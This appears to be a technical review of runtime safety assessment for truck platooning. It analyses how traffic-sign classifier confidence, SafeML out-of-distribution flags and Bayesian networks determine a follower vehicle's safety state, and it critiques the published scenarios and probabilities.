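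The output of a sign classifier fits neither description exactly. Of the 608 test images read as 80 in the example, 588 (97%) really were 80 signs, so a well-adjusted classifier would give these readings an average probability of 97%. This number already includes the base rates of the test, in which 60% of the signs were 80s, but not those of the road, where only 10% are. Dividing by the test's base rates removes them:

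(0.967 / 0.60) : (0.033 / 0.40) ≈ 19.6 : 1

This is the same ratio as the confusion matrix gave. The next table compares the options for a vehicle travelling at 75 km/h, which is speeding if the limit is 60:

| How the reading of 80 enters the network | P(limit is 80) | P(vehicle is speeding) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard evidence about the limit | 100% | 0% |
| 97% replaces the network's own probability | 97% | 3% |
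| 97 to 3 entered as a likelihood ratio | 77% | 23% |
| Likelihood from the confusion matrix | 69% | 31% |

If the base rates for the road are right, only the last row is correct.

### Calibration, and how it fails under shift

All of this requires the classifier's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that of all the readings to which it gives 60%, about 60% are correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

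ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Raw softmax outputs often fail this test because they are overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the logits (the scores before softmax) by a single number T. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 4, softmax gives the higher one 98%. With T = 2 it gives 88%, and the predicted label stays the same. Engineers choose T using labelled images held out from training.

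Those images normally come from the same source as the training data, so T contains no information about unfamiliar conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on satellite images. With a temperature fitted on clear images, the ECE under fairly heavy cloud went from 0.400 to 0.403, so confidence and accuracy still differed by about 40 percentage points. The study also tested two other methods, and one of them, a different type of output layer, roughly halved the overconfidence under severe cloud, but none of the three solved the problem. Satellite images differ greatly from traffic signs, but the reason for the failure applies to any classifier calibrated only on clear images.

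Some shifts reduce a classifier's confidence less than others. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared visible damage, such as noise or blur, with unfamiliar varieties of a familiar class. At the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on average for damaged images but by only 9.9 for unfamiliar varieties. On the road, an unfamiliar variety might be a speed limit on an electronic display when the training images show only painted signs. The classifier's confidence would then be especially misleading on a clear image of that display.

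More flexible corrections help only within limits. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) varies the temperature with an image's confidence rank, which is more stable under shift as long as the ranking stays roughly the same. That condition may not hold. In the Indian road tests by Mishra and colleagues, correctly read signs in the rain had confidences of 85% to 93%, and the decorative board that the classifier mistook for a direction sign had 89%. Other methods learn a temperature for each image from artificially altered pictures or additional data sets, which limits their use when the shift is unknown or keeps changing, as *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) points out.

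Another approach is to estimate the chance of an error from outside the classifier. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes "uncertainty wrappers" for traffic sign recognition. A wrapper estimates how input quality affects errors and checks, for instance by GPS position, that the vehicle is within the intended area of use. It combines the two into an upper bound on the chance of a wrong output, at a chosen level of confidence. This bound suits a safety network better than a softmax score does, but it depends on having test data from the relevant conditions.

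### An earlier design: dropout and the "Valid Speed Limit" node

*A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* (Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues) presents a platooning network for a leader and one follower, in which other vehicles or roadside equipment certify that the speed limit is valid. *Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues, 2021) extends this network and replaces the certificate with the estimated probability that the follower's own classifier is right. This version did not yet include SafeML.

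They trained the classifier on the German sign collection, and it reached at least 90% accuracy on the test images. The estimate has three parts:

- **Model uncertainty.** Dropout randomly switches off some of the classifier's units, here 20% of them. Engineers normally use it only in training, but Gautam and colleagues kept it on at runtime, ran each image through the classifier several times and averaged the softmax outputs. They then calculated the entropy of the average, H = −Σ p log p. For two classes, H is 0.33 if the average is 90% to 10% and 0.69 if it is 50% to 50%.
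- **Data uncertainty.** An extra output learns during training how noisy an image is, without needing labels for the noise.
- **Conversion to a probability.** They added the two values to get a total uncertainty U. Logistic regression then turned U into a probability of correct classification, using a curve of the form P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bU)), where b is negative.

The entropy of an averaged output also rises when the image is ambiguous, so adding a separate term for data uncertainty probably counts some of the noise twice. The logistic regression can correct the scale of the total, but only for images like those used to fit it.

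The predicted limit enters the network at the "Speed Limit" node, and the probability that it is correct enters at "Valid Speed Limit". Gautam and colleagues generated the data for all the other nodes artificially. In the cases they labelled B1 to B4, the follower drives at 40 mph under a limit of 50 and keeps a safe distance. Only the validity changes:

| Case | Validity of the speed limit | Most probable state | Its probability |
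|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 100% | S0: continue driving | 100% |
| B2 | 70% | S0: continue driving | 70% |
| B3 | 40% | S5: switch to ACC | 60% |
| B4 | 0% | S5: switch to ACC | 100% |

When every other condition is certain and satisfied, the probability of S0 equals the validity and the rest goes to S5. These cases confirm that the network passes the validity on correctly, but they don't test whether 70% was the right value or how the network combines it with other uncertain evidence. The action changes at 50% because it is based on the more probable of two states.

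The result depends heavily on how the number enters the network. If the network had started with a 95% probability that the limit was valid and treated B3's 40 to 60 as a likelihood ratio, the probability of S0 would have been 93%, and the follower would have stayed in CACC. The published figures match either a probability that replaces the network's own or a likelihood applied to a node that starts at 50%.

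"Valid Speed Limit" also leaves out what the sign might be if the classifier is wrong. In B2, all of the remaining 30% goes to S5. But if the real limit is 30, the follower is speeding at 40 mph and should slow down, whereas if it is 70, the error is harmless. A node for the actual sign, with likelihoods from a confusion matrix, would divide the 30% among these possibilities.

Distribution shift is also a problem for this design. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that dropout and other popular uncertainty estimates become much less well calibrated under shift. Arshadizadeh and colleagues cite the failure to address OOD inputs as one reason for adding SafeML. Their flag addresses that gap, but it replaces a graded estimate of correctness with a yes-or-no signal of whether inputs are OOD.

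### Do the two vehicles agree on the distance?

The follower and the leader each measure the gap between them, so the network can compare the results. In the design by Kabir and colleagues, detection quality is good if the follower detects the leader, the leader detects the follower, and their two measurements differ by no more than an allowed error:

|d_follower − d_leader| ≤ ε

The threshold ε for the difference between two sensor measurements is 0.5 metres, so measurements of 6.0 and 6.2 metres pass the check, while 5.5 and 6.2 metres fail. In the test case with the failing measurements, the speed limit was also unverified and the network's output was S5, so the case doesn't show whether sensor disagreement alone would lead to S5.

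Gautam and colleagues allowed an error of 2 metres. In B1 to B4, the vehicles measured 5 and 4 metres, which would have failed the original check. In those cases the allowed error was as large as the safe distance, so the check could hardly have caught a dangerous mistake.

The right value for ε depends on how accurate the sensors are. If both have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, their readings will differ by more than 0.5 metres about once in 2,500 comparisons. With a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, this happens about once in six comparisons. A check that fails that often would repeatedly switch the platoon to ACC because of ordinary measurement noise.

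A yes-or-no check also discards information about which sensor to believe. Corradini, Grigioni and colleagues, in *Balancing Accuracy and Interpretability in Multi-Sensor Fusion through Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, instead make the true distance a hidden node with an arrow to each sensor reading. The network then estimates the distance from all the readings and gives more weight to the accurate ones. For example, suppose that the follower measures 5.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the leader measures 6.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Weighting each reading by one over its variance gives

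(5.5 × 100 + 6.2 × 11.1) / 111.1 ≈ 5.57 metres

This is comfortably above a safe distance of 5 metres, although the two readings fail the 0.5-metre check.

Neither method works well if something affects all the sensors at once. In fog, for example, two sensors can agree while both overestimate the gap. Corradini and colleagues recommend adding nodes for such outside influences, with arrows to every sensor they affect, but they left these nodes out of their experiment with a small wheeled robot. In that experiment, their network's advantage over a plain average of the readings almost disappeared in simulated fog. The network's typical error was 6.2 centimetres in clear conditions, compared with 14.6 for the average, and 16.6 centimetres in fog, compared with 17.0.

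### Turning speed and distance into categories

A CPT needs a limited number of categories, but speed and distance are continuous. The platooning networks therefore represent them by whether the speed is within the limit and whether the distance is at least the safe distance. Comparing speed with the limit needs fewer categories than dividing speed into ranges, because the same two categories work for every speed-limit sign.

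The drawback is that the network treats all values on one side of a threshold alike. Arshadizadeh and colleagues report identical posteriors for a vehicle travelling at 60 where the limit is 80 and one travelling at exactly 80. At 81, the posteriors would change abruptly, although a real speedometer can hardly distinguish 80 from 81. Ben Mrad and colleagues give a similar example with ages. If "young" means under 20, a network treats a one-year-old and a 19-year-old alike but puts a 19-year-old and a 21-year-old in different categories.

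More categories reduce the problem but quickly enlarge the tables. A node with three parents needs 8 columns if each parent has two values and 1,000 if each has ten. Many of the columns would describe situations with little or no data.

One remedy is to let a value belong partly to two categories. In Ben Mrad and colleagues' example, a 19-year-old counts as 60% young and 40% adult. This suits a vague boundary, such as the one between a safe and an unsafe distance, because the danger grows gradually as the gap closes. A legal speed limit is exact, so any doubt about whether the vehicle is speeding comes from the speedometer. If the speedometer's error has a standard deviation of 1.5 km/h and nothing else is known about the speed, a reading of 79 under a limit of 80 means a 25% chance of speeding, and a reading of 81 means 75%. Entering these probabilities instead of "no" and "yes" removes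 the sudden jump without adding a category. A second version of Kabir and colleagues' network accepts such inputs, for example an 80% chance that the speed is within the limit.

### Missing readings

A Bayesian network can still produce an answer if a sensor returns nothing. It averages over the node's possible values, just as it averaged over Shift in the three-variable example:

P(state | evidence) = Σ_d P(state | d, evidence) × P(d | evidence)

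This is convenient but can be dangerous. If the distance is safe 95% of the time and the other evidence has no bearing on it, the network will be 95% sure that an unmeasured gap is safe. The calculation assumes that readings go missing regardless of the distance. Suppose instead that the sensor drops out in 1% of safe situations and 10% of unsafe ones. The probability that the gap is safe, given that the reading is missing, is then

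0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10) ≈ 0.66

A network can learn this only if "reading missing" is itself a possible observation.

Corradini and colleagues give each sensor a second node that records whether its reading is real or filled in, with an arrow to the node for the reading, so the network can treat filled-in values as less accurate. They fill each gap with the sensor's last value or, if there is none yet, with the greatest distance in their data. Both choices would need care in a platoon. If the gap between vehicles is closing at 5 metres per second, a reading half a second old overstates it by 2.5 metres, about half of the 5-metre safe distance that Kabir and colleagues used. If the network starts from the greatest distance, it treats the leader as far away until the first reading arrives. Corradini and colleagues also left out the last 0.8 seconds before the robot reached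 the sensors, when it was only partly visible and the measurements were poor, so their results don't cover the range at which a follower most needs an accurate distance.

Kabir and colleagues' more cautious design recommends ACC when a value needed to check the distance or the speed limit is unavailable, until the vehicle can check it again. This seems right for the distance, at least if the sensor that ACC relies on still works. Missing signs are harder to handle because vehicles in a platoon drive so close together that the ones in front often block the view. A follower that switched to ACC whenever it missed a sign would seldom stay in the platoon, so it needs either a certificate from other vehicles or the roadside, as in the original design, or an estimate of how long the last limit is likely to remain in force.

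## The platooning network: structure, inference and published results

The network that Arshadizadeh and colleagues published in 2025 developed from a method in which every condition is either true or false. In 2019, Kabir and colleagues replaced that logic with probabilities and defined six safety states for a platoon follower, S0 to S5. Arshadizadeh and colleagues added the classifier's label and the SafeML flag, and redefined S5.

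### From safety contracts to probabilities

Manufacturers normally complete the argument that a vehicle is safe before they sell it. This is hard for a platoon because the follower's manufacturer can't know which leader the vehicle will follow or how good that leader's speed sensor is. Worst-case assumptions would keep the platoon safe but make the gaps between vehicles too long to save much fuel. Conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) leave some conditions open for the vehicles to check while they drive. Schneider and Trapp (2013) showed in *Conditional safety certification of open adaptive systems* how to specify these certificates and turn them into models that a system can evaluate at runtime.

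A ConSert contains guarantees a system can give to others, demands it makes of others, and evidence it collects itself. *Overture*, Fraunhofer IESE's introduction to the method, explains that trees of AND and OR gates determine which guarantees currently hold.

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, worked out ConSerts for a platoon of two trucks. The follower can guarantee safe platooning at a short distance if all of these conditions hold:

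- The communication delay is below 300 milliseconds.
- The follower's measurement of its own speed is working properly.
- The leader guarantees that the speed it reports is wrong by no more than 2 km/h.

The leader can give this guarantee if it can measure its speed using both wheel sensors and engine speed. If the wheel sensors fail, it can guarantee only 4 km/h. The follower then offers a weaker guarantee, which means a longer gap but is still better than ending the cooperation.

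This logic is easy to check because the code for a monitor is short enough for a person to review. Fraunhofer IESE estimate that it takes about 150 fixed lines plus ten for each element of the ConSert. But the gates can't represent uncertainty. Suppose a guarantee needs five independent conditions and the vehicle is 95% sure of each. If the vehicle enters all five as true, the ConSert gives the guarantee, although the probability that they all hold is only 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

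Kabir and colleagues used Bayesian networks to represent this kind of uncertainty. Reich and colleagues, working on the same EU project, planned to add probabilistic reasoning to their runtime models because a vehicle's perception is uncertain.

### Two conditions and six states

In the 2019 method, engineers first list the states the vehicle can be in, assign an action to each, and build a network that estimates the state from measurable quantities. While driving, the vehicle enters its latest measurements into the network, updates it and selects an action. The method assumes that the engineers can foresee every state, so at runtime the vehicle only has to infer which one it is in.

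The follower has to satisfy two conditions:

distance to the leader ≥ safe distance

speed ≤ speed limit

Kabir and colleagues derived these states and actions from them:

| State | Situation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Distance safe, speed within the limit | Continue driving |
| S1 | Distance safe, speed over the limit | Slow down to the limit |
| S2 | Distance not safe, speed within the limit | Slow down until the distance is safe |
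| S3 | Distance not safe, speed over the limit | Slow down until both conditions hold |
| S4 | Distance not safe, speed over the limit, and much too close | Brake to a stop |
| S5 | Distance condition or speed limit cannot be verified | Switch to ACC |

A separate unit calculates the safe distance, and the network takes the result as given. Kabir and colleagues left the calculation out of their paper, but Reich and colleagues give a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a definition of safe driving published by Intel and Mobileye:

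d_safe = v_F ρ + ½ a_F ρ² + (v_F + a_F ρ)² / (2 b_F) − v_L² / (2 b_L)

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, a_F is its maximum acceleration during that time, b_F is its guaranteed braking, and b_L is the maximum braking expected from the leader. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

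If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, and the follower doesn't accelerate while reacting, the formula reduces to v_F × ρ. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, this gives 3.3 metres at 40 km/h and 7.5 metres at 90 km/h. The platooning experiments of 2019 and 2025 set the safe distance to 5 at every speed, so they test the network's logic but not whether that gap would be safe on a road.

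### Six cases with certain inputs

Kabir and colleagues first tested a version of the network in which every input is certain. They generated test cases at random and published six, one for each state. In all six, the two vehicles detected each other, the safe distance was 5 metres, and "too close" meant less than 2 metres:

| Case | Distance measured by follower / leader (m) | Speed / limit (mph) | Limit verified? | State |
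|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 6.0 / 6.2 | 48 / 50 | Yes | S0 |
| C2 | 4.0 / 3.9 | 47 / 50 | Yes | S2 |
| C3 | 6.0 / 5.9 | 37 / 30 | Yes | S1 |
| C4 | 1.8 / 1.9 | 37 / 30 | Yes | S4 |
| C5 | 4.2 / 4.4 | 77 / 70 | Yes | S3 |
| C6 | 5.5 / 6.2 | 48 / 50 | No | S5 |

The results all match the definitions. When the inputs are known with certainty, the network acts as a set of if-then rules, much like a ConSert, and its probabilities are all zero or one. The cases therefore confirm that the engineers entered the rules correctly.

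They don't include a follower that is much too close but within the speed limit. By the definitions, a follower 1.8 metres behind the leader at 25 mph under a limit of 30 is in S2 and should slow down. At 37 mph, as in C4, it is in S4 and should brake to a stop. The lower speed does reduce the danger, but the legal limit is a strange threshold between the two states. If the limit on the same road were 40, the follower in C4 would be in S2 too, although the risk of a collision would be the same. S4 should probably depend on the gap and the speeds of the two vehicles, not the limit.

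### An example with uncertain inputs

In the probabilistic version, each input is a probability. Kabir and colleagues give one example, in which the follower has an 80% chance of being within the speed limit. The network's output is 53% for S0, 13% for S1, 6% for S2, 1% for S3, 0% for S4 and 26% for S5.

These percentages are easy to reproduce. Suppose that the vehicle has a 74% chance of being able to verify both conditions and a 90% chance of being at a safe distance, and that these are independent of each other and of its speed. Neither number comes from the paper, but together they give almost exactly the published result:

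P(S0) = 0.74 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.53

P(S1) = 0.74 × 0.90 × 0.20 ≈ 0.13

P(S2) = 0.74 × 0.10 × 0.80 ≈ 0.06

P(S3 or S4) = 0.74 × 0.10 × 0.20 ≈ 0.01

P(S5) = 1 − 0.74 = 0.26

The network averages over the combinations of inputs that lead to each state. It doesn't need Bayes' rule here, because the arrows run from the measurements to the state. This is the reverse of the three-variable example at the start. (The 2019 paper sometimes calls the measurements "leaf nodes", a term that usually means nodes without children.)

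S5 has a probability of 26% because verification requires four checks to pass: the speed limit is valid, the first vehicle detects the second, the second detects the first, and their measurements agree. If each check has a 93% chance of passing and the checks are independent, all four pass with a probability of about 0.75. With ten such checks, that probability would fall to 0.48, and S5 would become the most probable state even though no single check was likely to fail. Adding checks to this kind of network therefore makes the fallback more likely.

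Kabir and colleagues select the state with the highest probability and suggest choosing the more safety-critical one if two are about equally likely. In the example, the follower is most likely in S0, so it continues driving.

### The 2025 network, node by node

Where the 2019 network used a certificate for the speed limit and Gautam and colleagues used an estimated probability, Arshadizadeh and colleagues use the SafeML flag. Their network has these main nodes:

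| Node | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Classifier label | The sign class that the classifier predicted |
| SafeML status | 1 if the monitor flags the image as OOD, 0 if it doesn't |
| Speed limit | The limit shown on the predicted sign |
| Speed check | Whether the follower's speed is within that limit |
| Safe distance | The smallest acceptable gap |
| Detection quality | Whether the two vehicles' distance measurements are good enough to rely on |
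| "Is it safe?" | Whether the follower is keeping a safe distance |
| Final state | The probabilities of S0 to S5 |

The classifier's label affects the outcome only through the speed limit, and the SafeML status is the only node that can lower confidence in the reading.

In the 2025 list, S5 means a critical failure of the machine-learning component, whereas before it meant that the vehicle couldn't verify its distance or the speed limit. The action is still to switch to ACC. The two definitions overlap, because when the classifier can't reliably read a speed-limit sign, the vehicle can't verify the limit. But a broken distance sensor fits only the old definition. Arshadizadeh and colleagues return to something like the old meaning when they explain a high probability of S5 as "a high level of uncertainty due to unreliable sensor input or statistical anomalies".

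Under either definition, S5 describes the quality of the follower's information, whereas S0 to S4 describe its position and speed. S5 can therefore be true at the same time as one of the others. For example, a follower that misreads a 100 sign as 60 and drives at 40 is within the limit even though its classifier has failed. But the network divides 100% among the six states as if only one could apply, so an increase in S5 reduces the total for the others even if the evidence about speed and distance hasn't changed.

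### One reading, from the sign to the state

The first flagged scenario in the 2025 results shows how the parts work together. A follower drives at 40 km/h past a 30 sign.

1. The classifier reads the sign as 60, and this label enters the network as certain.
2. The network sets the speed limit to 60.
3. The speed check compares 40 with 60 and finds the follower within the limit. It is really 10 km/h too fast.
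4. Both vehicles measure a distance of 6. This is more than the safe distance of 5, and the measurements agree exactly, so the distance and the detection quality are fine.
5. The monitor's p-value falls below 0.01, so the SafeML status is 1.
6. The network gives S5 a probability of 54.08%, followed by S4 with 21.72% and S3 with 12.54%. S0 has 2.42%.

S5 is the most probable state, so the follower switches to ACC. The flag is the only evidence of a problem. With the same speed and distances but no flag, S0 would have been the most probable state, at 42.47%, and the follower would have continued as before.

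The fallback doesn't fully solve the problem, because ACC controls the gap to the leader but the follower still has the wrong speed limit. Unless something else slows it down, the follower can keep driving at 40 in a 30 zone, though with a longer gap.

Every input in this example is certain, so the network has nothing to average over. If its arrows run from the measurements to the state, as they did in 2019, the last step is reading one column of the final node's conditional probability table. Arshadizadeh and colleagues don't print that table, so readers can't see how they got the result.

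### The published posteriors

The classifier in the experiments was a neural network trained on the German traffic-sign benchmark, which has more than 50,000 colour images in 43 classes. Arshadizadeh and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for validation. They focused on misclassified test images, which they treated as potential OOD inputs. They simulated the platoon and kept the distances at the values in the example above.

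They published 16 scenarios, six "without SafeML" and ten with it. The signs and speeds vary, but there are only four different sets of probabilities:

| SafeML flag | Speed compared with predicted limit | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Within | 0.4247 | 0.1372 | 0.1169 | 0.1513 | 0.1293 | 0.0407 |
| No | Over | 0.1019 | 0.0900 | 0.2049 | 0.3179 | 0.2456 | 0.0397 |
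| Yes | Within | 0.0242 | 0.0285 | 0.0638 | 0.1254 | 0.2172 | 0.5408 |
| Yes | Over | 0.0302 | 0.0410 | 0.0997 | 0.1761 | 0.2281 | 0.4249 |

With the distances fixed, the result depends on whether the speed is within the predicted limit and whether the out-of-distribution flag is set. When the speed is within the limit, the flag raises the probability of S5 from about 4% to 54% and reduces that of S0 from 42% to 2%. When the speed is over the limit, the flag raises the probability of S5 from 4% to 42%. In both cases, the flag makes S5 the most probable state.

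Several of the other numbers are harder to understand. In the first row, the follower is within the limit, the distance is safe, the sensors agree and there is no flag. If its inputs were known with certainty, the 2019 network would give S0 100%. The 2025 network gives S0 42% and gives S2, S3 and S4 a combined 40%, although those three states all meant that the follower was too close in the 2019 network.

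The second row has a similar problem. A follower that is speeding at a safe distance fits the 2019 definition of S1, but S1 gets only 9%, the second-lowest probability in the row, while S3 gets 32%. Arshadizadeh and colleagues describe S0 as fully safe and S3 as a sign of elevated risk, so the states may now form a scale of increasing danger that no longer matches the 2019 definitions exactly. On that scale, 32% for S3 would be reasonable for a vehicle driving at 90 where the limit is 60.

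That doesn't explain the last two rows. When the monitor has raised its flag, a speeding follower is slightly *more* likely to be in S0 (3.0%) than one within the limit (2.4%). The difference is too small to affect the action, but it is in the wrong direction. The lower probability of S5 in the last row could be the cause, since it leaves more for all the other states. Without the CPTs, there is no way to tell whether the designers intended this.

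The rows without a flag are also identical, to four decimal places, to the rows "without SafeML". Removing a monitor is not the same as having one that stays silent. If the flag simply isn't observed, a Bayesian network should average over both possibilities. With flags on 5% of images, for instance, a follower within the limit would have

P(S5) = 0.95 × 0.0407 + 0.05 × 0.5408 ≈ 0.066

The published value of 0.0407 most likely comes from running the same network with the SafeML status set to 0. That is a fair way to show what the flag changes, but it doesn't compare the new design with a network built to work without a monitor.

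### What the flag changed in each scenario

The posteriors depend on the predicted limit, so they don't show whether the follower was really speeding. The signs and speeds in the eight flagged scenarios do:

| Scenario | Actual sign | Read as | Speed (km/h) | Over the actual limit? | Over the predicted limit? | P(S5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 40 | Yes | No | 0.54 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 90 | No | Yes | 0.42 |
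| 3 | 100 | 60 | 40 | No | No | 0.54 |
| 4 | 30 | 80 | 40 | Yes | No | 0.54 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 90 | Yes | Yes | 0.42 |
| 6 | 80 | 80 | 40 | No | No | 0.54 |
| 7 | 80 | 120 | 40 | No | No | 0.54 |
| 8 | 70 | 60 | 40 | No | No | 0.54 |

The flag is most useful in scenarios 1 and 4, where the misreading hides real speeding. In scenario 2, it replaces unnecessary braking with a switch to ACC, which may be an improvement. In scenarios 3, 7 and 8, the classifier is wrong but the follower is well within both limits, so the error does no immediate harm.

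Scenarios 5 and 6 are false alarms in that the classifier read the sign correctly. The paper describes these inputs as wrongly flagged "as ODD", presumably a typo for OOD. Arshadizadeh and colleagues argue that the fallback is "non-disruptive" in such cases and fits a safety-first design.

This is plausible for a single false alarm in scenario 6, where the follower gives up a short gap for no reason and can presumably close it again later. It is less convincing in scenario 5, where the follower is driving at 90 past an 80 sign that it has read correctly. The flag changes the most probable state from S3, for which the 2019 action is to slow down, to S5, so a false alarm can replace the correct action with one that doesn't address the speeding.

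How disruptive fallbacks are also depends on how often they happen, which the experiment didn't measure. A platoon that switched to ACC once a week would be little affected, but one that switched at every tenth sign would keep opening and closing its gaps. ConSert monitors reduce this kind of problem by taking a majority vote over recent evidence. If 3% of familiar images raise a false alarm and the errors are independent, requiring two flags in three images would cut the rate to about 0.3%. The actual reduction would be smaller because successive frames look alike.

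The ConSerts of Reich and colleagues also include an intermediate step, in which the trucks keep cooperating at a longer gap. In the platooning network, S5 leads directly to ACC, so doubt about one road sign has the same consequence as losing the radio link.

### Misreads without a flag

Arshadizadeh and colleagues used their first six scenarios to show what happens without SafeML. They report that the network chose a safe state when the classifier was right, but also went on reporting a "fully safe" state after misreads, even if the follower was over the real limit. They count the last three scenarios as misreads:

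| Scenario | True class | Speed limit listed | Speed (km/h) | Most probable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 sign | 30 | 80 | S0 (0.4247) |
| 5 | 50 sign | 30 | 60 | S3 (0.3179) |
| 6 | 60 sign | 60 | 60 | S0 (0.4247) |

Scenario 4 is inconsistent as printed. A follower driving at 80 km/h under a predicted limit of 30 km/h should fail the speed check, but it is given the probabilities for a vehicle within the limit, and the paper labels the limit as higher than the speed. The most likely explanation is that the columns for the actual and predicted limits are swapped, so that the sign was a 30 and the classifier read it as 80. This would be the most dangerous error in the experiments, because the follower would be driving 50 km/h too fast with S0 as its most probable state.

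According to its numbers, scenario 6 is a correct reading. In scenario 5, the follower is over both limits, so the misread doesn't change whether it should slow down. So only scenario 4, once corrected, supports the claim that misreads pass as safe.

The claim still holds because the label affects the outcome only through the predicted limit. Any misread that makes the limit look high enough will therefore pass the speed check. Removing the flags from scenarios 1 and 4 in the second set would have shown this more clearly, because the follower would then be in S0 while driving at 40 past a 30 sign.

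The labels in the second set are unreliable too. The table's title describes all ten cases as misclassified samples "under low statistical distance", although four were classified correctly and eight have a flag, which is supposed to indicate a large distance. Arshadizadeh and colleagues use the two cases without a flag as examples of errors that "propagate unchecked", but the predicted class matches the true class in both.

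As a result, none of the ten scenarios includes a misread sign that SafeML failed to flag. An unflagged misread is the most important case for judging the design, because the network would produce the same probabilities as for a correctly read sign.

### How far the experiment goes

For each scenario, Arshadizadeh and colleagues set the speed and distances and read off the network's probabilities for a single moment. They did not simulate a follower switching to ACC, lengthening its gap or returning to the platoon, so the results don't cover collisions, braking or traffic flow. The results also don't show how the network's output would change over a few seconds, when the flag might turn on and off while the same sign is in view. The researchers list reasoning over time as future work, along with adjusting SafeML's sensitivity and testing on real hardware with more vehicles.

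Fixing the distances leaves half of the network untested. In every scenario, the gap is safe and the two measurements agree perfectly, so the results don't show how the network handles a flag when the follower is also too close. This combination would be a demanding test because, at a gap of 1.5 metres, the follower may need to brake at once, and a design in which the flag makes S5 the most probable state could switch it to ACC instead. ACC would presumably also open the gap, but perhaps not as quickly.

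The researchers concentrated on misread signs, so the experiment also gives no error rates for the flag. The CPTs must contain some assumption about these rates, since they turn a flag into a probability of 54% or 42% for S5. The paper doesn't explain where that assumption comes from, and other researchers would have to rebuild the table to replace it with their own measurements.

The experiment shows that a Bayesian network can use the result of a statistical test on pixels to change the recommended action, even when the speed and distance look normal.

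### Later versions and a return to contracts

The work also appeared at IMBSA, a symposium on model-based safety, on September 24, 2025, under the title *Incorporating failure of Machine Learning in probabilistic safety assessment and runtime safety assurance*. The abstract in the symposium's programme describes the same combination of SafeML, a Bayesian network and a platoon with traffic-sign recognition. It contains no new measurements and no mention of driving tests or a larger set of images.

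*CUBICS* (2026), by Herd, Kelly and Trapp, a co-author of the 2013 ConSerts article, also starts from safety contracts but adds probabilities to them. Each contract covers one machine-learning component and divides its ODD into situations, such as dry, calm daylight or a rainy, windy night. The contract records how reliably the component has worked in each situation, and new data from the road update that record.

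The contract also keeps track of how much evidence supports each estimate. It does so with subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r successes and s failures,

belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

where W is usually 2 for a yes-or-no outcome. If a classifier has read 8 of 10 signs correctly on rainy nights, the belief is 0.67 and the uncertainty 0.17. After 800 correct readings out of 1,000, the belief is 0.80 and the uncertainty only 0.002. An ordinary CPT could contain 0.80 in both cases, and nobody reading it would know that one of the numbers rested on ten signs.

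Herd and colleagues argue that a Bayesian network covering a whole system is particularly difficult to build and maintain because it has to capture every relevant dependency. The platooning network supports their point to some extent, since its probabilities are hard to explain even with only a few inputs. But their own method so far covers only individual components, and they leave combining several contracts to future work. It can estimate how reliable a sign reader is in the rain but can't yet combine that estimate with speed and distance to decide whether a follower should slow down, brake or leave the platoon.

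## Why one anomaly flag can dominate the inferred state

In all eight flagged scenarios of the 2025 platooning experiment, S5 was the most probable state, whatever the follower's speed and whether or not the classifier had misread the sign. Arshadizadeh and colleagues write that the flag "alone was sufficient to override otherwise normal sensor inputs", and they think this supports their design. Whether it does depends on how strongly a flag indicates that the classifier has failed, which the experiment didn't measure. However, the published probabilities show how reliable the flag would have to be to justify them.

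### The odds ratio

The odds of a state are the probability that it holds divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds ratio compares the odds of S5 with the flag raised to the odds with the flag not raised:

OR = [P(S5 | flag) / (1 − P(S5 | flag))] / [P(S5 | no flag) / (1 − P(S5 | no flag))]

For a follower within the predicted speed limit, the published posteriors give

OR = (0.5408 / 0.4592) / (0.0407 / 0.9593) ≈ 28

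and for a follower over the predicted limit,

OR = (0.4249 / 0.5751) / (0.0397 / 0.9603) ≈ 18

These are calculations from the paper's tables, not reported results. They apply only to a follower at a safe distance whose sensors agree with the leader's, because the researchers did not vary distance or sensor quality.

The difference between 28 and 18 is odd because the monitor uses only the image, so its error rates shouldn't depend on whether the vehicle is speeding. This difference suggests that whoever filled in the probability tables didn't start from the monitor's error rates.

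### The three-case rule

With a flag this strong, three rules are enough to reproduce the most probable state in every published scenario:

1. If the flag is raised, the state is S5.
2. If the flag is not raised and the speed is over the predicted limit, the state is S3.
3. Otherwise, the state is S0.

Fifteen of the 16 scenarios fit as printed. The other fits only if the table has its actual and predicted limits swapped, which seems likely for the reasons given earlier.

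A programmer could write this rule in a few lines without probabilities. The network may do more than the rule when the distance is unsafe or the sensors disagree. A vehicle could also use all six probabilities instead of only the largest. But other evidence doesn't outweigh a flag in any of the published scenarios.

The flag could also be about half as strong without changing any of the published actions. This assumes that weakening it leaves the other five states in the same proportions to one another. S5 would then remain the most probable state until the odds ratio fell to about 11 for a follower within the limit, or about 10 for one over it.

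### What kind of monitor would justify these odds?

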